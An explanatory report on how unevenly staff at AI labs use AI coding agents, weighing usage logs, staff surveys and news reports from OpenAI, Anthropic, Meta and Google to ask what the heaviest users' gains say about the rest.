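# Uneven use of AI assistants among researchers and teams inside AI labs

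## What counts as AI use in a lab, and what counts as a gain?

An AI lab is a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Lab employees use the models themselves, often before the public can, and many technical staff spend much of the working day using an AI assistant. "AI assistant" here means any AI tool used at work, from one that finishes a line of code to one that works alone for hours.

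A small group of researchers in AI labs keeps many AI programs running at once, while some skilled colleagues hold back. Labs and forecasters want to know whether the rest will eventually work the same way as the small group. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as use and what counts as a gain, and people often use these terms to mean different things.

### The technical jobs

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with lab researchers and policy experts, divides research work between two roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve the lab's limited computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs to prevent crashes, find bugs, and build the datasets and simulated environments in which models train. Many people do some of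 both.

A scientist's week might include one or two new ideas, a day of reading and meetings, and a long stretch of working out whether an effect is real. An engineer spends far more time on code and more time looking after machines. There are few good figures on how they divide their hours. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assumed that coding took half of a lab researcher's time before AI. This was roughly the median guess among the people Kwa asked, and Kwa stressed that it was uncertain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would track what researchers do on their screens. The paper's list of activities includes familiar ones, such as debugging, monitoring runs and reading papers, as well as the newer work of instructing AI assistants, reviewing their output and working out why they went wrong.

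Infrastructure engineers keep a lab's computing systems running. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in a lab's research workflow, including keeping large computer clusters healthy and busy, recovering them quickly after a failure, and keeping the service that answers customers' requests stable. Much of this work is unplanned. In one example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked the company's model, Claude, to investigate. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, a task that would normally have taken two or three days.

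Product engineers build customer-facing applications and features on top of existing models. Chan and colleagues exclude them from their count of AI researchers. This affects averages, because a figure for "engineers at the lab" may mix people who improve the models with people who improve the applications.

All these jobs involve review. A colleague normally reads a change before it enters the shared codebase, and at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer now does too. The mix of work changes with seniority. Anthropic describes new staff fixing a faulty export button, more experienced staff finding out why a network slows under load, and the most senior staff deciding what the team should build next quarter.

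### From completion to agents

What it means to use AI at work has changed since early 2025. Code completion, the oldest of these tools, proposes the next line or two while a programmer types. With a chatbot, the programmer describes a problem in words, reads the reply and copies the useful part into an editor. Anthropic dates this way of working to 2023–2025. Coding agents, which came next, carry out multi-step work by themselves. They read files, change code, run it, look at the error and try again. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex that April. By mid-2026, agents at Anthropic were delegating hours of work to other agents. Coding changed first, and *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had already identified coding and debugging as the tasks where AI could speed up research most.

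Through August 2025, the average OpenAI worker spent under a tenth of their tokens (the units of text that a model handles) on Codex, according to OpenAI's summary *How agents are transforming work* (2026). By June 2026, Codex was the main AI tool in every department, including legal. But the line between a chatbot like ChatGPT and an agent like Codex is not sharp. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI usage study behind that summary, measured how often a request led the model to call an external tool. In one week of June 2026, this happened in 60% of exchanges with Codex and 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT. Counting agent users by product would therefore include someone who only asks Codex questions.

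### Measures of use

The simplest measure is the share of staff who used the tool in a given week or month. It counts a person who asked one question the same as a person who ran five agents all week, and it stops changing once nearly everyone uses the tool. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of active users and messages to become less informative as agents spread.

An employee can instead estimate what share of their work they do with AI, but the answer depends on whether they count hours, tasks or finished output. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt points out that people also spend time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and that it is unclear how much of the work to credit to the AI. Tracking software would record AI use directly, but Chan and colleagues concede that it would still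 miss the mental effort of checking an AI's work and any thinking that people do away from the desk.

Output tokens, the text that a model generates, are a rough measure of how intensively people use AI. An agent that spends an hour stuck on a bug generates more tokens than one that finds it at once, so a high count can come from good delegation or bad. Totals also hide differences between people. Johnston and colleagues found that, among engineers at companies that buy OpenAI's products, Codex accounted for 88% of all output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT, but only 27% of the average engineer's. The minority who had taken up Codex generated most of the text.

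Agent running time is the total time a person's agents were active in a day. OpenAI's version adds together the time of agents that run in parallel, so one person's total can exceed 24 hours. It excludes pauses of more than half an hour, when the agent is usually waiting for its user. Ten agents running for an hour and one agent running for ten hours both total ten hours. Counting how many agents ran at once distinguishes those two cases, but neither measure shows whether anybody used the result.

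In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason, according to Kwa, is that an AI may take more lines to do the same thing. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, though that range is based on only ten developers. Another reason is that some of the extra code is code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central guess was that eight times the code had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Counting lines also misses useful work that produces no code, such as correctly deciding not to run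 an experiment.

### Four kinds of gain

In its May 2026 survey of technical workers, METR gave the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. To put numbers on this, suppose the researcher works 40 hours and AI is no help for 39 of them. In the remaining hour, an agent builds the dashboard, which would have taken ten hours by hand. The project hardly needed the dashboard, so say it was worth two hours of ordinary work.

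| Kind of gain | What it means | The week with the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gain | How much less time the tasks actually done took because of AI | 40 hours instead of 49, or about 1.2x (10x on the dashboard alone) |
| Value gain | How much more useful the person's whole output became because of AI | 41 hours' worth of work instead of 40, or 1.025x |
| Researcher uplift | How much faster researchers would have to work, without AI, to match what they do with it | 1.025x, if every researcher had the same week |
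| Lab-wide speedup | How much faster the lab's overall AI progress goes because of AI | Less than 1.025x |

The researcher could report a tenfold gain in all honesty, and the project would be 2.5% further along.

METR (2026), in an earlier note, calls such work a "Cadillac task", meaning something a person does only because AI has made it quick. But speed increases more than value even when people choose their tasks sensibly. In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and preparing pull requests (packages of code changes for colleagues to review). A document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to four of each.

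Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 24 hours, so the speed gain is 3x. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a gain of 1.67x. The value gain lies in between, at 2.24x if value is the square root of documents times pull requests, which makes an extra pull request worth more to someone who has more documents. This ordering holds for people who divide their time to get the most value and correctly judge where AI helps them. It may not hold for someone who misjudges that or who runs agents simply because they enjoy it.

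Some new work goes beyond dashboards. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, which was presumably worth having. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but that measures speed rather than value. Anthropic presents the case as work that would not have happened otherwise, which suggests that nobody there had thought it worth four years of an engineer's time.

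Researcher uplift measures the gain for a lab's whole staff rather than for one person. Greenblatt calls it serial labour acceleration. It is how many times faster every employee would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the lab to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for that speed-up. Greenblatt considers doubling a lab's staff much less useful than doubling the staff's speed, and warns that an AI that does 90% of the work is worth far less than a tenfold uplift.

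Lab-wide speedup is lower still. Experiments need computing power, which does not increase just because researchers work faster, and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. With rough allowances for both, Greenblatt estimated that a researcher uplift of 4x would make AI progress 1.75x faster.

### What hangs on the numbers

Greenblatt worked with 4x because of a poll Anthropic ran in March 2026. It covered 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, and the median respondent reported producing around four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt's own estimate of researcher uplift was about 1.55x. If researcher uplift had been 4x, Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that fully automates coding would have moved from four years away to about 1.3. How respondents interpret one question in a staff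 poll can therefore shift a forecast by more than two years.

What counts as a gain can also affect safety decisions, since Anthropic uses a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold when it assesses the risks of automated research. METR has urged labs to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers before the people whose output is being assessed. Toner and colleagues say that what the public knows about automation inside labs depends almost entirely on what the companies choose to release.

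### Two readings of the heavy user

A poll median also doesn't show who is gaining. Suppose a lab's heaviest users get far more done than their colleagues. One explanation is that they learned sooner than others how to split up a job, brief an agent and check the result, and that the rest will follow as the tools improve and the habits spread. If so, their gains today would be a fair forecast for the whole lab. Johnston and colleagues take a similar view of OpenAI as a company. They suggest that because its staff know the models well, get training and face no limits on use, their habits may show what other workplaces will look like once the obstacles are gone.

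The other explanation is self-selection. An engineer who mostly writes well-specified code with automatic tests gains a lot from an agent, and so uses it a lot. A scientist who mostly judges ambiguous results gains little and is right to use it less. METR points out that individuals also select in this way during the day, using AI most for the tasks where it helps them most. If this explanation is right, heavy users' gains are real but depend on who they are and what they work on, and the average gain would be smaller if a manager made everyone use the same tools.

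Chan and colleagues suggest watching for a widening spread in researchers' performance, as a sign that AI has begun to separate those who use it well from those who do not. Such a spread would fit either explanation. A better test is whether light users get the same value from the tools once they take them up. Rising use alone will not settle the question, because a reluctant scientist can end up running as many agents as an engineer but produce mostly dashboards.

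## How unequal is AI use among a lab's staff?

Almost everyone at OpenAI uses a coding agent in a given week, but some people use agents far more than others. In June 2026, the median employee had agents running for two and a half hours a day, while the top 1% had about 71 hours or more a day, added up across all their agents. These figures come from OpenAI's own usage records. The evidence from Anthropic, Meta and Google is rougher, and people have publicly disputed how many Google engineers have adopted agents.

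### OpenAI's usage records

Johnston and colleagues compared three groups: people on personal plans, people whose employers pay for a business plan, and OpenAI's own workers. Software sorted the requests by type of task, so the researchers did not have to read anybody's messages. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. The company has an interest in showing that people use its product heavily, but usage logs are harder to exaggerate than survey answers.

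| June 2026 | OpenAI workers | Business plans | Personal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Almost all (in a week) | 17.3% (in 28 days) | Under 1% (in 28 days) |
| Share of all output tokens that came from Codex | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a saved "skill" that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

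The 99.8% figure shows that OpenAI's staff have almost entirely stopped using ChatGPT for work. It is weak evidence of how much AI use differs among them, because it could be just as high if a few dozen people ran nearly all the agents.

Running time is a more useful measure of how unequal use is. On Thursday, 11 June 2026, the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, an employee's agents ran for about 71 hours on an average day, which is 28 times as long and equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

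The real gap may be wider, because Johnston and colleagues left out anyone who did not use Codex on the day in question, and including those people would lower the median. They also left out agents that a user had launched in bulk from a script. Some of the heaviest users presumably launch agents this way, so their use would be undercounted.

Johnston and colleagues also measured the most agents each person ran at once over a week. They counted two agents as simultaneous if the agents worked in separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users reached five or more, about 61% peaked at two to four, and 10.7% never went above one.

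A weekly peak can overstate how many agents someone usually runs. Someone who ran five agents for one minute on Monday counts the same as someone who ran five all week. Three agents running at once accumulate 2.5 hours of running time in 50 minutes, so a typical OpenAI employee could be running several agents for about an hour and then doing something else. The heaviest users keep their agents running overnight.

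Light users of Codex at OpenAI seem to have learned at least some of its features. In one week, 96.2% of Codex users at the company used at least one skill, which is a saved set of instructions that an agent can reuse. This is easy to do because some skills come with the product, but only 30.4% of Codex users on business plans did it.

OpenAI sets no limit on how much its staff use AI, so rationing does not explain the spread either. Differences between jobs must explain some of it, since the running times cover lawyers and recruiters as well as engineers and researchers. The gap between two engineers on the same team could be much smaller than 28 to one.

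### Why averages mislead

When only some people have taken up agents, an average can give a very poor idea of where the AI work is happening. Among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, for example, Codex made up 26.8% of the average engineer's output tokens but 88.3% of the group's total. The average counts every engineer equally, while the total weights each engineer by how much text they generate.

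Suppose 100 engineers generate 1,000 million tokens, and 27 of them use only Codex while the other 73 use only ChatGPT. If the Codex users generate 883 million of those tokens, they average about 33 million each. The ChatGPT users generate the remaining 117 million, an average of about 1.6 million each. The average Codex user therefore generates roughly 20 times as many tokens as the average ChatGPT user.

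This is a simplification, because many engineers use both products, but the gap remains after allowing for that. If 40 of the 100 engineers used Codex at least some of the time, those 40 would still have generated at least 883 million tokens, and would average at least 11 times as many as a colleague who only used ChatGPT. Among legal staff at these companies, Codex made up 1.9% of the average person's tokens and 17.6% of the group's total. If nobody used both products, the average Codex user in that group generated about 11 times as many tokens as the average ChatGPT user.

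Tokens are only a rough measure, so none of this means that the Codex users did 20 times as much work with AI.

Labs tend to publish totals, which have the same problem. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. The total would be 75% if every engineer had AI write three-quarters of their code, but also if a quarter of the engineers had AI write all of theirs, the rest used no AI, and each AI user produced nine times as much code as each of the others. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the total. Nor can we tell how evenly Anthropic's staff use AI from the company's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code.

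In October 2026, Pichai said that this measure, the share of code written by AI, was no longer relevant at Google and that the company now follows productivity and quality instead (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). The Chinese journalist 龙, citing a podcast interview with Pichai, reported in *谷歌CEO最新访谈* that code output inside Google rose by 30% within four weeks of the launch of its model Gemini 4 Argon, while the rate at which engineers had to undo changes fell by about a third. These figures are also company-wide, so the 30% rise could mean that everybody sped up a little or that a few people sped up a lot.

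### The very top of the range

The 99th percentile leaves out the heaviest users. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the top person on OpenAI's leaderboard of employee token use used 210 billion tokens in one week of March 2026. That averages nearly 350,000 tokens a second, tens of thousands of times faster than anyone can read, so this person can have looked at only a tiny fraction of them. The count probably includes input as well as output tokens, and agents read the same files repeatedly, so it is not comparable with the output tokens in the OpenAI study.

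An unofficial leaderboard at Meta, which develops its own AI models, gives a rough idea of how far the top user was above the average. An employee built it to track token use across a workforce of more than 85,000. Over 30 days, the total passed 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per person. The top user's count was 281 billion, about 400 times the average and nearly half a percent of the company's total. Munis estimated that this person's use cost more than $1.4 million, based on a price of $5 per million tokens.

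Many of Meta's 85,000 employees do not write software, which lowers the average and makes the top user look more extreme than they would among engineers. A more serious problem is that some employees left agents working for hours just to raise their totals on the leaderboard, which ranked the 250 biggest users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Meta had also told staff that it would expect "AI-driven impact" from them in 2026, so both status and performance reviews gave people reasons to use tokens whether or not the work was worth doing. Neither Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, nor Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, made the top 250.

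The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it. In June, *Tokenminimizing* (Mann, 2026) reported that Meta would limit its employees' token use, only weeks after pushing them to adopt AI. The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* adds that a memo to about 6,000 employees warned that internal use was on course to cost billions in 2026 and announced token budgets from 2027. The gap between heavy and light users at Meta will then depend partly on each team's budget.

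### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

A lab has to ask its staff what they think they are getting from AI, because token counts don't measure that. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic 2025). Its best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old.

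On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. Fourteen percent of them (18 or 19 people) reported gains of over 100%, and Anthropic calls this group its "power users". People who used Claude for more of their work also tended to report larger gains.

Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, but 45% of respondents did not use it for debugging every day. When Anthropic asked how Claude affected the time they spent on various kinds of task, the answers clustered at the two extremes. Some people saved a lot of time, while others spent significantly more, often because they had to clean up Claude's code or work out what it did. A few of those who spent longer were happy about it, because they were testing more thoroughly or persisting with problems they would once have dropped.

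The spread depends partly on how Anthropic recruited these people. It posted the survey in several internal Slack channels and got 68 responses. It also picked 20 teams from the organisation chart and messaged five to ten people on each. Of the 207 people it messaged, 64 (31%) replied. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded, who were probably keener than most.

Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong feelings about Claude, good or bad, may have been more likely to answer. If so, the survey has too many people at the extremes and too few who use Claude now and then without thinking much about it. For example, suppose that nine of the 64 people who replied to a direct message, or 14%, said they had more than doubled their output. If none of the 143 who didn't reply would have said so, the true share among the people Anthropic messaged would be about 4%. This assumption is deliberately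 harsh, but it is consistent with the survey data.

The answers were also not anonymous. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the form that respondents filled in, asks first for their name and later for their team. Employees of the company that makes Claude might hesitate to write, under their own name, that they hardly use it. Anthropic warns that respondents may have been too positive for this reason.

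The survey also obscures differences at both ends of the range. It asks what share of people's work involves Claude in bands of 20 percentage points, starting with 0–20%. Someone who refuses to use AI gives the same answer as someone who uses it for half a day each week, so the survey cannot show how many refusers Anthropic had. The highest option in the question about gains is "more than 100%", so an engineer who slightly more than doubled their output would give the same answer as one who increased it tenfold.

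This makes the average uncertain as well. To calculate an average gain of 50% from boxes, Anthropic must have assigned a number to the top box. If it used 110%, but the people in that box had really gained 300%, the true average would be about 27 points higher, at 77%, since 14% of respondents were in that box. The average therefore depends heavily on 18 or 19 people, whose gains the survey measures least precisely. They may also have misjudged their own gains.

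### The dispute over Google

The argument about AI use at Google concerns the lightest users as much as the heaviest. In April 2026 Steve Yegge, a programmer and blogger who used to work there, posted about a conversation with a friend who had been a technical director at Google for about 20 years. Willison (2026) collected the post and the replies to it.

Yegge wrote that Google's engineers had adopted AI about as much as engineers at John Deere, the tractor company. Across most of the industry, according to Yegge, 20% of engineers use agents heavily, 20% refuse outright, and 60% still use a chat tool or something like Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Google supposedly had the same split. Yegge blamed a long industry-wide hiring freeze, which meant nobody was joining from other companies to tell Google how far behind it was.

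Addy Osmani replied on Google's behalf that the post did not match the state of agentic coding there. He said that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agents every week, and that staff had access to Google's own coding tools, custom models and systems for running teams of agents. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false" and suggested that Yegge's friend do some actual work. A week later, Yegge wrote that Google employees from several parts of the company had contacted him anonymously and broadly supported the original claim.

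The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Whether their figures conflict depends on how many software engineers Google has, which Osmani did not say. If it has 50,000, then 40,000 weekly users would be 80% of them, and the remaining 20% could be the refusers Yegge described. If it has fewer, Yegge's figure for refusers is too high.

If Osmani's number and Yegge's percentages are both right, a lot of Yegge's middle 60% must use agents at least occasionally. For the top 20% alone to contain 40,000 agent users, Google would need 200,000 software engineers, about as many people as its parent company employs in all jobs.

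That is quite plausible, because Cursor can also run agents, and an engineer who mostly asks a chatbot questions might let an agent make one small change each week. Osmani would count that engineer as a weekly agent user, and Yegge would include them in the 60%.

OpenAI's records show that almost everyone there uses Codex each week, but the number of agents they run varies. Over the week, 29% of Codex users ran five or more agents at some point, while 11% never ran more than one.

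It is harder to tell whether a large group refuses to use AI at all. Yegge's percentages are suspiciously round. They came through one friend, and they look like a rule of thumb for the whole industry that Yegge then applied to Google. The people who wrote in afterwards were self-selected, and anyone who thought the post was wrong had less reason to write in secretly. Osmani's number probably came from real usage data, but it counts the lightest weekly user the same as the heaviest. Much of the rest of the reply described tools that were available to engineers, which doesn't show that engineers used them.

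Reporting from the same month gives Yegge some support. Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* quotes a Bloomberg article in which people familiar with the company said that some engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all. Business Today (2026) reports that these sources were executives and current and former employees who spoke anonymously. The passages that the two outlets reported give no numbers, and engineers who struggle to adopt AI coding are not necessarily refusing to use it. But the article suggests that Google had a group of engineers at the low end of AI use whom a count of weekly users would miss.

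The Decoder reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote a memo requiring every engineer working on Gemini, Google's main family of models, to use internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks. Brin would have had little reason to require this if all of them were already doing it. The Decoder also reported that Google tracks the use of its coding tool, so the company probably has the data to settle the argument with Yegge.

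Some of the inequality at Google came from its own rules. According to the Bloomberg article, most employees could not use rival products such as Claude Code or Codex because of security concerns, though they could request an exception for a business reason. Google's own coding tools were split among about half a dozen products with different names. Some Google DeepMind staff, however, were using Claude to write code. Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google* described tension between the Claude "haves" and "have-nots" while Google was pressing more employees to adopt AI.

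This makes light use harder to interpret at Google than at OpenAI, where staff can run as many agents as they like. A Google engineer who rarely used an agent in April 2026 might have had little use for one, or might have preferred Claude Code to the company's own tools, as some did, but lacked an exception to use it.

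## Which teams and tasks use AI most?

Engineers were the first lab staff to adopt coding agents, and at OpenAI the other departments had followed by spring 2026. Between November 2025 and June 2026, use grew fastest in research. Much of the work researchers give AI is coding, though, and evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI still helps least with deciding what to work on.

### Departments at OpenAI

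OpenAI does not ration AI, so differences between its departments are easier to interpret than differences inside Google. For each department, OpenAI compared the median person's combined ChatGPT and Codex output tokens in June 2026 with the median for November 2025. The first column of numbers below comes from OpenAI, and the other two are calculated from it.

| Department | Rise in the median person's output tokens | Average time to double | November level needed to equal engineering in June |
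|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 56x | 38 days | 48% of engineering's |
| Customer support | 32x | 44 days | 84% of engineering's |
| Engineering | 27x | 47 days | 100% |
| Legal | 13x | 60 days | 208% of engineering's |

The figures 56, 32, 27 and 13 measure growth from each department's own starting point, so they don't show that researchers use AI most and lawyers least. The chart from Johnston and colleagues sets every department to 1 on 1 November 2025 and does not give the number of tokens. A department that hardly used AI in November could increase its use 50-fold and still use less than one whose use grew tenfold.

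The last column shows how much a department would have had to use AI in November, relative to engineering, to match engineering by June. Legal would have needed about twice engineering's usage. That is very unlikely, because agents usually generate far more text than chatbots, and engineers moved to agents months before lawyers did. So the median lawyer almost certainly still generates less text than the median engineer. Research would have needed only about half of engineering's usage, which is quite possible. The median researcher may now generate more text than the median engineer, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

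The departments also look more alike when their growth is measured by doubling time. Research doubled its use about every five and a half weeks and engineering about every seven, which compounds over seven months to 56-fold and 27-fold growth. Use grew at least tenfold in every job function at OpenAI.

Some of the growth came from people changing tools. The average engineer had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025, but in January Codex's share of use in legal and recruiting was still close to zero. That share rose to about 20% by early April and then to 75% within a month, while the company ran training sessions and collected feedback from staff. The tools were also improving, so it is hard to know how much the training contributed. By June, the average engineer generated 99% of their output tokens with Codex, and the average lawyer or recruiter more than 85%.

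A lawyer who switches from a chatbot to an agent will probably generate several times as much text even if the workload stays the same. This could explain much of legal's 13-fold rise. Engineers had already made much of the switch by November, so more of their 27-fold rise must have come from giving agents more tasks or longer ones.

OpenAI also sorted Codex's output by type of work. In data science and research, the largest category was engineering and coding. In finance, marketing and operations, the largest was knowledge work, such as preparing documents, although more than a quarter of what business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. The growth in research therefore seems to be largely growth in coding, though counting tokens somewhat overstates coding's share, because an agent that writes and tests a data pipeline generates far more text than one that answers which of two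 results to trust.

### Teams at Anthropic

The best evidence on individual teams at Anthropic is older. Along with its staff survey, Anthropic analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Software labelled each August transcript with one main task, and Anthropic then compared the teams.

The pre-training team, which works on the first and largest stage of training a model, used Claude Code mostly to build new features (54.6% of its transcripts), and much of this work was running extra experiments. The security team used it mainly to understand code (48.9%), in particular the security implications of parts of the codebase. The infrastructure team used it most often for infrastructure work.

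Employees in non-technical jobs used Claude Code mostly for debugging (51.5% of their transcripts), such as fixing network problems or trouble with Git, which tracks changes to code. Another 12.7% involved data science. Before coding agents, many of these people would presumably have asked an engineer for help.

Two research teams did the most front-end development, which means building the part of a program that people see and click on. It made up 7.5% of transcripts for the alignment and safety team and 7.4% for the post-training team, which trains models further after pre-training. Both teams often used it to chart their data. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI lets researchers work outside their specialism. That may be right, but more than 92% of each team's transcripts were about something else.

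These percentages show how each team divided its Claude Code use among tasks, not how much it used Claude Code. Each team's figures add up to 100%, however many transcripts it produced. If each non-technical employee started two sessions a week and each pre-training researcher started fifty, the first group's 51.5% for debugging would mean about one session per person each week, while the second group's 54.6% for new features would mean about 27. Each transcript also counts once, whether it records a quick question or an afternoon of work.

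Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Work on new features rose from 14.3% of transcripts in February to 36.9% in August. Anthropic sampled each period in proportion, so it can tell that the mix of tasks changed but not whether people did more of any one task. If total sessions tripled over those months, a task whose share halved would still have grown by 50%.

The team figures show that people in very different jobs delegated some of their work to Claude, though often not the hardest part. For example, a security engineer could have Claude explain a piece of code but still had to decide whether it was dangerous, and a pre-training researcher could have Claude set up another experiment but still had to interpret the result.

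### From debugging to design

In Anthropic's survey, 55% of respondents used Claude every day for debugging, 42% for understanding code and 37% for building new features. Daily use was less common for high-level design and planning, data science and front-end development.

These figures depend on how often each task comes up as well as how useful AI is for it. Almost every programmer has bugs to fix on a given day, but many go for weeks without doing front-end work. Anthropic says this is probably why the figures for data science and front-end work are low, but it says those for design and planning are low because people tend to keep those tasks for themselves.

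In the transcripts, unlike in the survey, building new features was the most common use in August, ahead of debugging. Both rankings can be true because the survey ranking is based on counts of people and the transcript ranking on counts of sessions. For example, an engineer might ask for help with one bug each day and then spend ten sessions on a new feature on Thursday.

In almost every category of task, respondents reported on average that Claude helped them spend a little less time and produce much more. The gains were smallest for design and planning. Only people who already used Claude for a task reported on it, so the design and planning results come from those who had thought it worth trying. Colleagues who had not tried it would probably have gained even less.

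But design and planning was also one of the fastest-growing uses, rising from 1.0% of transcripts in February to 9.9% in August. Staff said the split between the work they delegated and the work they kept was always changing. Over the same six months, average task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. A typical task at 3.2 was finding out why a Python module would not load, and a typical task at 3.8 was building a caching system. The number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to about 21.

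A session would count as planning even if someone asked Claude for three designs and rejected them all, so more planning sessions do not mean that Claude was making the decisions. The category also covers decisions about how to structure a program, which are much narrower than decisions about what a research team should study.

### Execution in 2026

By June 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, Claude could handle much vaguer engineering tasks than at the time of the survey. An engineer supplied the goal, and Claude could often work out the method.

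Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions by difficulty and has another copy of Claude judge whether each one succeeded without the user having to correct it. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. The rate depends partly on which problems users choose to bring to Claude, but a 50-point change is too large to dismiss for that reason.

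Claude has improved just as much at the hands-on parts of research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they do not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison with the researcher is still fair.

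In another project, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance (0%) and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents devised every experiment themselves and closed 97%.

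The agents had a lot more time. They worked a total of 800 hours, whereas two people working normal hours for a week would work about 80, and they used about $18,000 of computing. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. More importantly for the question of judgment, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring system, so the agents could try an idea, look at the score and try another.

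AI use also varies by task within both engineering and research. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals in both fields. A senior engineer deciding what a team should build next quarter relies on judgment as much as a scientist does. Research probably lags engineering in AI use overall because it involves more of these decisions, and because it can take months to tell whether a choice was good.

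### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure one kind of research judgment directly. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

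Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

The test doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when it knew the researcher's choice could have been better. The company acknowledges this and uses the test mainly to compare models over time. When it ran the test on 127 other moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

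Together, the two results give a rough estimate of how a model would do over a whole project. Suppose its suggestion is better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time when the researcher is about to take a detour and 20% of the time otherwise. If one decision in five is a detour, the model has the better idea about 29% of the time. Detours would have to make up more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions for that figure to reach 50%. Many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and the best model may do better than the 20% that Anthropic gives for its models in general. But the estimate suggests that, in the spring of 2026, a researcher who always followed Claude's advice would have done worse than one who ignored it.

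A researcher can also ask for a suggestion and then decide whether to take it. Claude would often have had a better idea at the moments when people went wrong, so a second opinion could save a lot of wasted work. But nobody knows at the time which moments those are, so the researcher still needs the judgment to recognise the better of two ideas.

The test also provides little evidence about larger choices. Deciding what to check next when a training run crashes is a choice within an investigation that someone has already decided to pursue. Anthropic thinks people still have the advantage in larger choices, such as whether the run was worth the computing power or whether the whole approach is a dead end.

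### The newest models

Anthropic's later system cards, the documents that labs publish about a new model's abilities and risks, still rate its models as less capable than its staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated Opus 5.5 as equal to or slightly better than the earlier model at AI research and development, but still far from able to substitute for research scientists and engineers.

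Both cards mention engineers as well as researchers, so they are not evidence that research in particular lags. They also set a high bar, because a model could do nine-tenths of an engineer's tasks better than the engineer and still be unable to take over the job.

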